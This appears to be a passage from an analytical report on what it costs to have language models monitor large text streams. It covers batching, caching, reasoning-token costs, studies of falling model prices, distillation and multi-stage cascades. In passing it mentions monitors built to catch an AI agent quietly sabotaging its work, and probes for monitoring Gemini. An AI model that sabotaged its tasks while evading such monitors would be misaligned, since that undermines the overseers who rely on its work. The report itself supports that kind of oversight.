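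Putting many messages into one request removes most of this cost. With 100 messages after a single instruction, the model reads 2,000 tokens for 1,500 tokens of messages, and r falls to 1.33. With 1,000 messages it falls to 1.03.

Caching also reduces the cost. The intermediate results for an instruction depend only on the instruction and whatever comes before it, so if every request opens with the same words, the provider can store the results and load them instead of recomputing them. The instruction therefore has to come before the messages. For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI charges 25% more than the normal input price to store text for 30 minutes and 90% less each time a request reuses it, so caching saves money from the second request onwards. With the instruction cached, reading a single message costs about four times as much as the message alone would, compared with 34 times without caching.

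The table below gives the cost of checking a million 15-token messages with GPT-6 Luna at standard prices. The figures are based on a 50-token verdict for each request and exclude the small charge for storing the instruction.

| Method | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages alone, with no instruction or verdict | $1.50 | $0 | $1.50 |
| One message per request | $51.50 | $25.00 | $76.50 |
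| One message per request, instruction cached | $6.50 | $25.00 | $31.50 |
| 100 messages per request | $2.00 | $0.25 | $2.25 |
| 100 messages per request, instruction cached | $1.55 | $0.25 | $1.80 |
| 100 messages per request, instruction cached, 1,000 thinking tokens per request | $1.55 | $5.25 | $6.80 |
| One message per request, instruction cached, 1,000 thinking tokens per request | $6.50 | $525.00 | $531.50 |

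Grouping saves more than caching because it also reduces the number of verdicts. The saving depends on the model writing one short answer for the whole group, such as a list of the messages it flags. If it wrote 50 tokens about every message, the operator would still pay the $25. Grouping may also affect accuracy. Messages from the same conversation give the model useful context, but in a long list of unrelated messages it may overlook something it would have caught if it had read the message alone. An operator would have to test how large the groups can get before the model misses too much.

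### What thinking adds

The last two rows of the table include the cost of hidden reasoning, or thinking, which is charged at the output price. Using a thousand thinking tokens for each group of 100 messages nearly quadruples the total. Using a thousand for every message would cost about 350 times as much as reading the messages alone.

Two of the models that Zhuang and colleagues tested show the effect on real hardware. Both have 32 billion weights and received the same input, 16 requests at a time. WiNGPT-2.7 wrote 345,000 tokens and cost 36 cents. WiNGPT-3.0, which reasons at length before it answers, wrote 3.4 million tokens and cost $3.47. It cost nearly ten times as much as WiNGPT-2.7, and its average score was about four points higher (69.6 compared with 65.5). WiNGPT-3.5, a newer model, scored 76.2 for 34 cents, but it ran 48 requests at a time, which is more economical.

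Some jobs do need the model to think. When the GDELT Project had Gemini 2.5 Flash catalogue the stories in its television captions, reading the captions cost $5,693 at the batch price of 15 cents per million tokens. Writing the catalogue cost $17,322, and thinking cost another $15,861. Altogether, the project paid about $1.02 for each million tokens the model read, nearly seven times the input price. The model invented material extensively when thinking was turned off, but the project measured no inventions in the catalogue when it was on.

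A monitor's cost per token should be much closer to the input price if it writes nothing about most items and uses few thinking tokens on them. The number of thinking tokens is hard to predict from the length of the text. In the GDELT Project's data, the correlation between input tokens and thinking tokens was only 0.57, and most broadcasts took at least 1,500 to 2,000 thinking tokens. The project recommends running a representative sample first to estimate the cost of output and thinking.

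## How fast the price of reading falls

Someone who cannot afford comprehensive monitoring today may be able to afford it later, because the price of reading keeps falling. To estimate when, they need to know how fast the constant-quality price is falling. The constant-quality price is the lowest price a buyer can pay for a fixed level of performance on a given date.

Sellers seldom change a model's price once it is on sale. Instead, they release a new model that is better for about the same money, or as good for less, so the price of any one model is a poor guide to how fast the price of reading falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that they fell by only about 7% a year. An operator who kept using the same model would have saved very little. The savings go to operators who keep switching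 to cheaper models, and after each switch they have to check that the new model catches what the old one caught.

### Measuring a constant-quality price

Researchers usually choose a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. The table below applies this method to the 43.9% that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The data come from a 2025 study by Epoch AI, and each price is a blend of the input and output prices.

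| Date | Cheapest model that matched GPT-3 | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | $60.00 |
| September 2022 | GPT-3, after a price cut | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 Chat 13B | $0.56 |
| December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | $0.20 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The price fell by a factor of about 860 in just under three years, or roughly tenfold a year. Only one of the six drops came from a seller cutting the price of an existing model.

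### Why the published rates differ

Epoch AI repeated this exercise for six benchmarks and a range of scores, and found that prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 per year. The fastest falls were all in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI warned that they might not persist. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. But GPT-4 had scored only 33% on those questions, and guessing would get about 25% on a test with four options. Many small models can match a score that low, so the factor of 40 is weak evidence about the price of understanding difficult text.

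The 2025 study also compared prices per token, which ignores how many tokens a model uses. Epoch AI itself later called the study less than ideal evidence, both for this reason and because it was probably unusually vulnerable to contamination (test questions leaking into a model's training data).

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the token problem by pricing whole benchmarks. Their group at MIT took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (the same PhD-level science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. They then fitted this equation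 to each benchmark:

log(price) = β0 + β1 × score + β2 × time + error

The coefficient β2 measures how price changes over time among models with the same score. The score enters on a stretched scale, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. For the science questions, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, which corresponds to a β2 of about −1.67 a year, since e^1.67 ≈ 5.3.

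The main analysis excluded every model that was both more expensive and worse than an earlier one, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore it. Prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year for science, 11.7 for mathematics and 4.7 for software, which the paper summarises as 5 to 10. The 90% confidence intervals are wide: 2.4 to 11.5 for science, 5.3 to 25.9 for mathematics, and 0.7 to 32 for software. The software interval extends below 1, so those data are consistent with no fall at all. With all models included, the factors were lower, at 3.8 for science, 7.0 for mathematics and 1.6 for software.

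Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better technology from that of shrinking profit margins. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Among open-weight models, prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for science and 4.7 for mathematics. Chips of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Dividing by that leaves a factor of a little over 3, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one).

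Another way to adjust for performance is to divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs one cent and is right half the time, a correct answer costs two cents. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this measure, and according to Gundlach and colleagues, it shows the cost of a correct answer falling by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 on another. Small models contributed most to the progress on basic arithmetic problems, and reasoning models to the progress on complex ones. Having a model vote over several attempts or revise its own answer rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra cost, so having a monitor read everything several times may not be worthwhile.

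The largest recent estimate of this kind comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It found that this cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), puts the yearly fall at 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Its most striking example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, which an OpenAI reasoning model from January 31, 2025 reached for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall.

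The example depends a good deal on the end date. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut in Luna's price on July 30, 2026, the same day that "just under 18 months" ends. If Roodman and Bye used the reduced price, as seems likely, the same comparison a day earlier would have given a fall of about 145-fold. Both falls are very large, but one seller's decision can greatly change a measure that depends only on the cheapest model.

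CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post on a software company's blog, reports an even faster fall, by a factor of about 30 over the previous year. It uses measurements of cost per task from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Two studies find much slower falls because they measure something else. Du fitted separate trends to economy, mid-range and flagship models, using 60 posted prices from 2020 to 2026. Economy prices halved every 1.10 years, mid-range prices every 1.55 years and flagship prices every 3.59 years, or falls by factors of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2 a year. The fits are poor, with time explaining 19% of the variation in economy prices and 3% in flagship prices. More importantly, the models in each tier kept improving, so the trends track the price of whatever counted as an economy or flagship model at the time. The flagship trend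 would be relevant to an operator who always used a current flagship. That policy is reasonable for some purposes, but it leaves little to gain from waiting for lower prices.

Zhu adjusts for quality across the whole market, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability score for each model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. For each month, the study estimates how price rises with capability among all the models on sale, then tracks how far that relationship shifts. This produces a "hedonic" price index, which statistical agencies have long used for computers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4).

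A price index of all models includes many that a buyer looking for the lowest price would never choose, so it should fall more slowly than the price of the cheapest adequate model. This probably explains only part of the difference, because Zhu reports that even the prices of the cheapest models at each capability level fell more slowly in these data than in the other studies. The studies also cover different periods and use different benchmarks.

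| Study | Prices from | What it tracks | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2021 to early 2025 | Cheapest price per token for a benchmark score | 9 to 900 |
| *Cost-of-Pass* | Up to early 2025 | Cost per correct answer in mathematics | 3.2 and 24.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest cost per question for a benchmark score | 13 |
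| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | Cost per task at a given capability | About 30 |
| Du | 2020 to 2026 | Price of a market tier | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Price at a given capability, all models on sale | 1.7 |

### The fall slows with age

Roodman and Bye's most useful result for monitoring is that the fall in cost slows over time. When a model first reaches a level of performance, the cost of that level falls by 66% a quarter, or a factor of 75 a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. The factor of 13 is an average over levels of different ages. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors and better technology quickly remove it.

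The prices for matching GPT-3 follow this pattern. They fell by a factor of about 17 a year from November 2021 to December 2023, and by a factor of about 3.5 a year from then to October 2024. They can't have fallen much faster since, because the cheapest model in Du's data from March 2026 cost one cent per million tokens. Even if that model matched GPT-3, the price had fallen by at most a factor of seven in a year and a half, or 3.7 a year.

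The price of reaching a given score does not always fall more slowly over time. The price of matching GPT-4's score on MMLU fell by a factor of about 11 a year up to May 2024, and about 34 a year from then to February 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash brought it down to 18 cents. But when Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on the science questions, they found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7 in the lowest. The low scores were reached earlier and are easier to reach, so these data cannot show whether age itself slows the fall or whether easy abilities have less room to get cheaper.

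There is good reason to expect less room for further falls, because much of the fall comes from small models learning to do what only large ones could do before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that there is probably a size below which a model cannot have strong general abilities as an agent, however well its developers distil it. Simple reading tasks must have a similar but lower limit. Running a small model on chips that are kept busy already costs only about a cent per million tokens. Once the model can't shrink any further, the price can fall only as fast as chips and the software that runs them improve. The 30% yearly fall in chip prices by itself lowers the price of reading by a factor of only 1.4 a year.

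The rate after two years is less clear. If it kept slowing in the same proportion, it would be about 1.7 after four years. A level of performance that is two years old today would then take 2.8 years to become ten times cheaper, and would never become more than about 20 times cheaper. This is only an extrapolation from two points, and the rate might equally settle at 3 or 4 for a long time. A 100-fold fall in the price of an old ability is therefore far from guaranteed.

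### Which rate suits monitoring

Models could already do most of a monitor's work tolerably well in 2023, such as sorting messages by topic, summarising a conversation or noticing that someone is discussing a bomb. CatalystNeuro makes the general point that much useful work needs only a model that is good enough, applied many thousands of times. The price of these monitoring tasks has already been through its steepest fall, so the 13-fold average overstates how fast it is falling now, and the 75-fold rate does not apply.

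The 4.7 is a better starting point, but it is probably still somewhat too fast, because the abilities in question are more like three or four years old than two. Also, newer models need fewer tokens to reach the same answer, and the studies of cost per answer include this saving, which is mostly unavailable to a monitor. In Epoch AI's example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. The number of tokens fell nearly ninefold, but each token cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. For a monitor that reads a fixed amount of text and writes almost nothing, the shorter reasoning would have saved nothing, and the higher price per token would have raised the cost.

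A factor of about 3 a year therefore seems a sensible central estimate for how fast the price of routine reading falls, with 4.7 as the fast case and 1.7 as the slow one. The central figure is a judgement, because no one has published a price series for monitoring tasks, but it is close to what Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms alone.

Subtler tasks, such as recognising a coded conversation or an AI agent that is quietly sabotaging its work, may require one of the strongest current models. That is expensive now, but if the past pattern holds, its price will fall much faster than the price of simple sorting. A forecast therefore has to use a starting price and a rate of decline for the same kind of task. Monitoring would look affordable too soon if the forecast applied the faster decline, a factor of 13, to the ten cents per million tokens of today's cheapest closed model, and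 too late if it applied the slower decline, a factor of 3, to the strongest model's $8.

All of these rates are for text. Zhu's data exclude audio, and the other studies' benchmarks are written questions. The price of transcription, which is most of the cost of monitoring speech through hosted services, could change at a quite different rate.

### The crossing date

If the price falls by the same factor every year, the time until it reaches the threshold price is:

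years = ln(current price / threshold price) / ln(yearly factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an operator could afford to monitor a stream at 2 cents per million tokens, and the cheapest adequate model costs 10 cents. The price has to fall fivefold, and ln(5) is 1.61. If the price falls by a factor of 3 each year, the wait is 1.61 divided by ln(3), which is 1.10, so it lasts about a year and a half. The wait is just over a year at a factor of 4.7, and about seven and a half months at a factor of 13. A negative answer means the price has already crossed the threshold.

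| Yearly factor | Wait for a 10-fold fall | Wait for a 100-fold fall | Extra wait if the true cost is twice the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.3 years | 8.7 years | 16 months |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8 months |
| 4.7 | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 5 months |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 4 months |
| 13 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 3 months |

The last column shows why rough token counts can still give useful dates. Underestimating the number of tokens by half delays the crossing by less than a year at any factor of 3 or more. An error in the rate shifts the date more when the price has further to fall. The factors of 3 and 13 give dates about ten months apart for a fivefold gap and almost two and a half years apart for a 100-fold gap.

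The formula assumes a fixed threshold price. If the number of tokens grows by 50% a year while the budget stays the same, the threshold falls by a factor of 1.5 a year. If the price of reading falls by a factor of 4.7 a year, the gap between the two then narrows by a factor of only 3.1 a year.

The calculation also assumes that prices fall smoothly, but they fall in steps. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and nano in September. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. A calculated date is therefore best treated as the middle of a period of about a year, during which a single model release may take the price past the threshold in a day.

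### Will the fall continue?

AI companies have raised a great deal of money from investors and can afford to sell below cost for a while. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, the reader Nils Lehr argued that prices may have fallen partly because companies subsidise their users, and that the curve would be much flatter if it included their losses. OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna in July gives some grounds for suspicion. The company attributed the cut to efficiency gains, but said one set of software improvements had cut serving costs by 20% (quoted in Willison, 2026). Unless OpenAI had found other savings, the new price is below cost if serving Luna used to cost more than a quarter of the old price.

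Open-weight models provide more reassuring evidence. A company that hosts a model someone else trained has little reason to lose money on every token for years, yet the prices of these models fell by a factor of more than 4 a year at the frontier. The running costs of small models are also low enough to explain most of the market prices near ten cents. A subsidy distorts the trend only while it is growing, since a constant one lowers every price in the same proportion. The table shows that if a subsidy ended suddenly and the price doubled, the crossing date would be eight months later at a factor of 3 a year, which would not change the broad conclusion.

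A more serious problem is that benchmarks may not represent the work. Developers train models to do well on well-known tests, and Epoch AI acknowledges that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. To test how much this could matter, Zhu removed six benchmarks with signs of contamination. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the suspect tests had exaggerated the distances between them, and without those tests the estimated rate of decline fell by about half under two of the three statistical methods. A November 2026 report listed among Epoch AI's *Publications* describes a test of six models on practical tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

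Classifying a message is more like answering a benchmark question than an employee's work is, because the task is short and has a checkable answer. The gap should therefore be smaller for monitoring, though nobody seems to have measured it. An operator can avoid the problem by building a private test from a few thousand messages that people have labelled, and recording the cheapest model that passes it each quarter. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, signing as Mira, argues that the full price of AI work includes retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and that this price falls much more slowly. That is right, but the cost formula already counts those checks separately, as the alarm cost A.

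The best available models, by contrast, have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods improve models largely by teaching them to make use of longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they run the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any fixed ability falls quickly after a model first achieves it. If a task cost $50,000 when a model could first do it, and the cost fell tenfold each year, it would cost $500 after two years.

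The reply holds for monitoring as long as the task stays fixed. The task may change, because people who know that a model reads their messages can change how they write. If they turn to hints and code words, the monitor needs a better model, and the operator has to pay for a newer, more expensive level of performance. The added cost depends on how many people do this, and none of the price studies can help estimate that number.

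Finally, hardware may run short. AI companies are already competing for scarce memory chips, and Google plans to double the price of one of its mid-range models in January. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that capital spending at five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, so further expansion depends increasingly on outside funding.

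Supply is nevertheless growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The second figure matters more for monitoring, because reading depends mainly on arithmetic. Whether this growth keeps prices falling depends on demand, which is also rising quickly. But cheaper chips have contributed only a small part of the fall in prices so far, and Du even estimates their contribution at slightly below zero. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the yearly price fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models would slow from a factor of 4.6 to 3.2. Prices would stop falling altogether only if chips became about three times more expensive every year or algorithms stopped improving.

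## Cutting the bill with small models and cascades

An operator who cannot afford to have a strong model read everything can reduce costs now instead of waiting for prices to fall. One option is distillation, which trains a small model to do a single reading task nearly as well as a strong one. Another is a cascade, in which a cheap model reads everything and passes only suspicious items to a more expensive one. Either can cut the bill by a factor of ten or more, but usually misses some cases that the strong model would have caught.

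### How distillation pays for itself

In distillation for a reading task, a strong model, the teacher, labels a sample of the items, for example as threatening or harmless. The operator then trains a small model, the student, to give the same labels, and the student reads the remaining items.

*LittleLearner* (2026), a project to train language models only on text suited to young schoolchildren, used classifiers to select that text from a large collection of web pages. Labelling the whole collection with one of Google's Gemini Flash models would have cost about $46 million, so the researchers had a model label part of it and trained the classifiers on those labels.

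Labelling and training are a fixed cost, and the student then saves a little on every item it reads. It pays for itself after this many items:

break-even volume = (cost of labelling + cost of training) / (large model's cost per item − student's cost per item)

Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, estimated each of these costs for a hospital task: reading reports of head scans and recording whether any bleeding in the brain was recent or old. GPT-4o labelled 2,000 reports for $4.88, and training Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, on those labels cost another $1.17. The trained Gemma model then cost 0.016 cents per report, compared with 0.24 cents for GPT-4o. The saving covers the initial $6.05 after about 2,700 reports, or 900 a year over three years.

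That break-even is a little too favourable. The 0.016 cents is based on an $8,000 chip running 4,000 hours a year for three years, but 900 reports would use it for only 12 minutes a year. A hospital that bought the chip for this task alone would have to process more than three million reports to recover its cost. The lower figure holds for a hospital that already owns a suitable chip or can rent one by the hour.

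Suppose a monitor checks items of 1,000 tokens each, slightly more than one person writes in messages in a day. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 5.2 cents per item if it read a 500-token instruction each time and wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict. GPT-6 Luna would cost 0.0175 cents per item with the same instruction and a 50-token verdict. A distilled classifier needs no instruction and might cost 0.001 cents per item. This assumes a price of one cent per million tokens, about the cost of running a model with 8 billion weights on a busy chip, and many classifiers are much smaller. Checking a million items would cost $52,000 with Claude Fable 5.2, $175 with GPT-6 Luna and $10 with the classifier.

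If Claude Fable 5.2 labels 5,000 items for $260 and training a student model on them costs $20, the fixed cost is $280. The student recovers that cost after about 5,400 items if the alternative is having Claude Fable 5.2 read everything, but only after 1.7 million if the alternative is GPT-6 Luna. At one item per person per day, a company of 1,000 people would need more than four and a half years to produce 1.7 million items, while a city of a million people would need two days. Distillation therefore makes sense for a small operator only if the task requires an expensive model.

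### Finding enough examples

The fixed cost can be much higher if the items sought are rare. Mansuri and colleagues trained their student on 500 reports of each kind of bleeding. If only one message in 10,000 is relevant, a teacher would have to read about five million messages to find 500 examples, which would cost $260,000 with Claude Fable 5.2. Searching first with GPT-6 Luna would cost $875, and the stronger model could then label only the messages that search found. However, the examples would leave out anything GPT-6 Luna missed.

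Mansuri and colleagues also trained students on reports invented by GPT-4o instead of real ones. These students did no better than the same model without any training, and the invented reports cost $33, compared with $5 for labelling real ones. The researchers tested only one way of generating reports, so a better method might still work.

The operator can also choose more carefully which items the teacher labels. *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the Federal Reserve by sorting 125,179 public comments by type of commenter. The software picks a comment at random, and the partly trained student estimates the probability of each label. If the most likely label has a probability of 95%, the comment has a 5% chance of going to the teacher. If that probability is only 40%, the chance is 60%. A simple statistical classifier trained this way reached 90% accuracy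 with 875 labels, compared with 2,075 when the teacher labelled comments at random. For DistilBERT, a small language model, the method saved only 10 to 20% of the labels, partly because such models tend to be overconfident, which makes their probabilities a poor guide to which comments the teacher should label.

Grouping items in one request makes labelling cheaper, as it does monitoring. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, using eight models and 3,962 tweets that experts had already coded. Asking all the questions about 25 tweets in one request cut the token cost by more than 80%. Six of the eight models stayed within two percentage points of their usual accuracy with up to 100 tweets per request.

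### The cost of keeping up

A student trained on last year's data may not recognise new slang or new topics in the news. The operator has to relabel and retrain from time to time, which turns the fixed cost into a recurring one. If the student in the monitoring example needs a $280 round every month, the yearly cost is $3,360. It then has to classify about 20 million items a year to be cheaper than GPT-6 Luna, or 65,000 to be cheaper than Claude Fable 5.2.

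Monthly retraining is a guess, because none of these studies measured how quickly a student goes out of date. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a large platform that has a language model label about a million items a day to measure how common certain kinds of content are. Inexpensive existing classifiers score the billions of other items that users see each day, and the language model's labels show what each range of scores means in practice. With items like those in the example, labelling a million a day would cost about $64,000 a year with GPT-6 Luna and $19 million with Claude Fable 5.2. For an operator this large, keeping a classifier up to date can cost much more than training it.

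### How much accuracy a small model loses

Small models do nearly as well as large ones on simple classification tasks. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three small models from the BERT family, which label text but cannot generate it. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison at Walmart on survey answers. The table shows the best small model and the best large model on each task. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

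| Task | Small model | F1 | Large model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | RoBERTa | 94.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 |
| Short phrases, positive or negative | BERT | 94.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4 |
| News by topic | RoBERTa | 94.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 |
| Encyclopedia entries by type | BERT | 99.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 |
| Survey answers, 16 classes | RoBERTa | 96 | GPT-3.5 | 83 |
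| Brain bleeding in scan reports | Gemma 3 12B, distilled | 84.5 | GPT-4o | 85.0 |

The comparison favours the small models because, in the first four rows, they had learned from tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, while the large models saw a few at most. Some of their advantage probably comes from learning where each dataset's makers drew the line between categories. Only the last row includes a distilled student, and its result is based on 100 test reports. A student also inherits its teacher's weaknesses. GPT-4o identified old bleeding poorly (an F1 of 48), and the student scored 46.

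The cost advantage has also shrunk. Valdes Gonzalez found that a million requests cost $5 to $33 with the small models and $192 to $2,702 with the large ones. But GPT-6 Luna's input price is a twenty-fifth of GPT-4o's. With the same short prompts and with one-word answers, a million requests to it would cost about $8 to $34, almost the same as with the small models. The small models ran on ordinary processors, though, and would probably cost much less on a busy AI chip. A student model is now cheaper than the cheapest hosted models only if its operator runs it efficiently.

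Small models do worse when the meaning is implicit. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study from TikTok, compared a conventional video classifier with a 7-billion-weight language model adapted to video and trained on the company's moderation labels. The classifier's best F1 was 37 and the language model's was 61. The study reports that conventional classifiers handle explicit violations reliably but often fail on suggestive images or subtle misinformation. For a monitor looking for veiled threats, the gap is probably closer to this one than to those in the table.

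### What a cascade costs

A cascade uses the expensive model only for the items that need it. *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) made the idea well known with a face detector that processed 15 video frames a second. Nearly every patch of a picture contains no face, so the detector's first checks discarded most patches after very little computation, and later checks spent more time on the rest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) applied the idea to language models with FrugalGPT, which sends a query to a cheap model first and moves on to a more expensive one if the answer looks unreliable.

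The average cost per item in a three-stage cascade is:

cost per item = c1 + e1 × c2 + e1 × e2 × c3

Here c1, c2 and c3 are the costs of one check at each stage, and e1 and e2 are the escalation rates, the shares of items that the first and second stages pass on. Every item goes through the first check, so the average cost can't fall below c1.

Suppose the distilled classifier from the earlier example reads everything, GPT-6 Luna reads what the classifier flags, and Claude Fable 5.2 reads what GPT-6 Luna flags. The table shows the cost of monitoring a million items this way.

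| Classifier passes on | GPT-6 Luna passes on | Classifier | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | $10 | $9 | $260 | $279 |
| 1% | 10% | $10 | $2 | $52 | $64 |
| 1% | 1% | $10 | $2 | $5 | $17 |

Having Claude Fable 5.2 read everything would cost $52,000, so even the most expensive of these cascades saves more than 99%. In the top row, 93% of the bill comes from the 0.5% of items that reach Claude Fable 5.2, and halving the classifier's cost would save less than 2%. In the bottom row, the classifier accounts for most of the bill. The first and last stages cost the same when c1 equals e1 × e2 × c3, which happens here when one item in 5,200 reaches Claude Fable 5.2. Operators above that rate should focus on reducing escalations or finding a cheaper last stage, and those below it should focus on making the first stage cheaper.

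Falling prices would reduce the cost in the top row most. Evidence on price trends suggests that in a year the price of the strongest model's abilities might fall by a factor of 13 and the price of routine reading by a factor of 3. The $279 would then drop to about $26.

### Measured savings on text

A two-stage cascade saves money only if c1 + e1 × c2 is less than c2, where c1 and c2 are the costs per item of the cheap and expensive models, and e1 is the fraction of items passed to the expensive one. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that this depends on how many items the cheap model can settle by itself. If the cheap model costs a third as much as the expensive one, it has to settle more than a third of the items for the cascade to save money.

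*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) describes a cascade in which a small model sorted users' requests by what they wanted and passed 30% of them to the larger Gemma 4 31B. The cascade was as accurate as Gemma 4 31B alone (94.2%) at 37% of the cost, which implies that the small model cost only about 7% as much per item. On a task where the same small model was right only 60% of the time, it passed on 94% of the items and the cascade saved 3%. Another cascade, in which a model called Kev-9B passed on 56% of its decisions, cost 8% more than using the larger model for everything and was no more accurate. Kev-9B must therefore have cost about half as much per decision as the larger model.

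*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports cascades that cost 54 to 61% as much as a leading model alone. When the second model was cheap, its price was within a factor of three of the first model's, so doubling the first model's price eliminated the saving. Mathur and colleagues saved far more with a larger price difference. Their combination of RoBERTa and GPT-3.5 cost 4.4% as much as GPT-3.5 alone and reached an F1 of 97.5, higher than either model achieved by itself. That percentage would be hard to match now that large models are much cheaper.

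The savings also depend on how well the small model's confidence predicts its mistakes. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading students' work, each pairing a small and a large model from the same company. The cascades cut costs by 76% with Anthropic's models, 49% with OpenAI's and 81% with Google's. But the confidence of Google's small model was a poor predictor of its mistakes, and that cascade agreed with human graders measurably less often than Google's large model did.

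An operator must choose how confident the small model has to be for its answer to stand. Operators usually have the large model label a sample, then pick the lowest confidence threshold that still meets a target, such as 90% agreement with the large model. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) showed that this can be very unreliable with small samples. A leading earlier method, designed to miss its target at most 10% of the time, missed it more than 75% of the time in some cases. The paper's new method keeps sampling around each candidate threshold until the evidence is strong enough. It guarantees the target with a chosen probability and needed up to 86% fewer calls to the large model. The guarantee covers only agreement with the large model, which can itself be wrong.

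These text cascades have to label every item, so the small model passes on whatever it is unsure about. A monitor's first stage can pass on only what looks suspicious, which is usually a much smaller share. The first stage of TikTok's system, for example, compares each new video with a bank of known violations and drops 97.5% of the videos. Wang and colleagues put the system's cost at 1.5% of running the language model on every video. The formula would give at least 2.5%, so the two figures probably have slightly different bases, but the saving is clearly large. When a monitor watches an AI model, the first stage can be cheaper still, because a small classifier can reuse signals the model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, cut the cost of one such check about fiftyfold.

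### Whether a third stage helps

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared cascades of different lengths, built from a pool of eight models, on five benchmarks. At the same budget, two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 percentage points in the others. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the next, so a middle model often receives questions it cannot answer reliably either.

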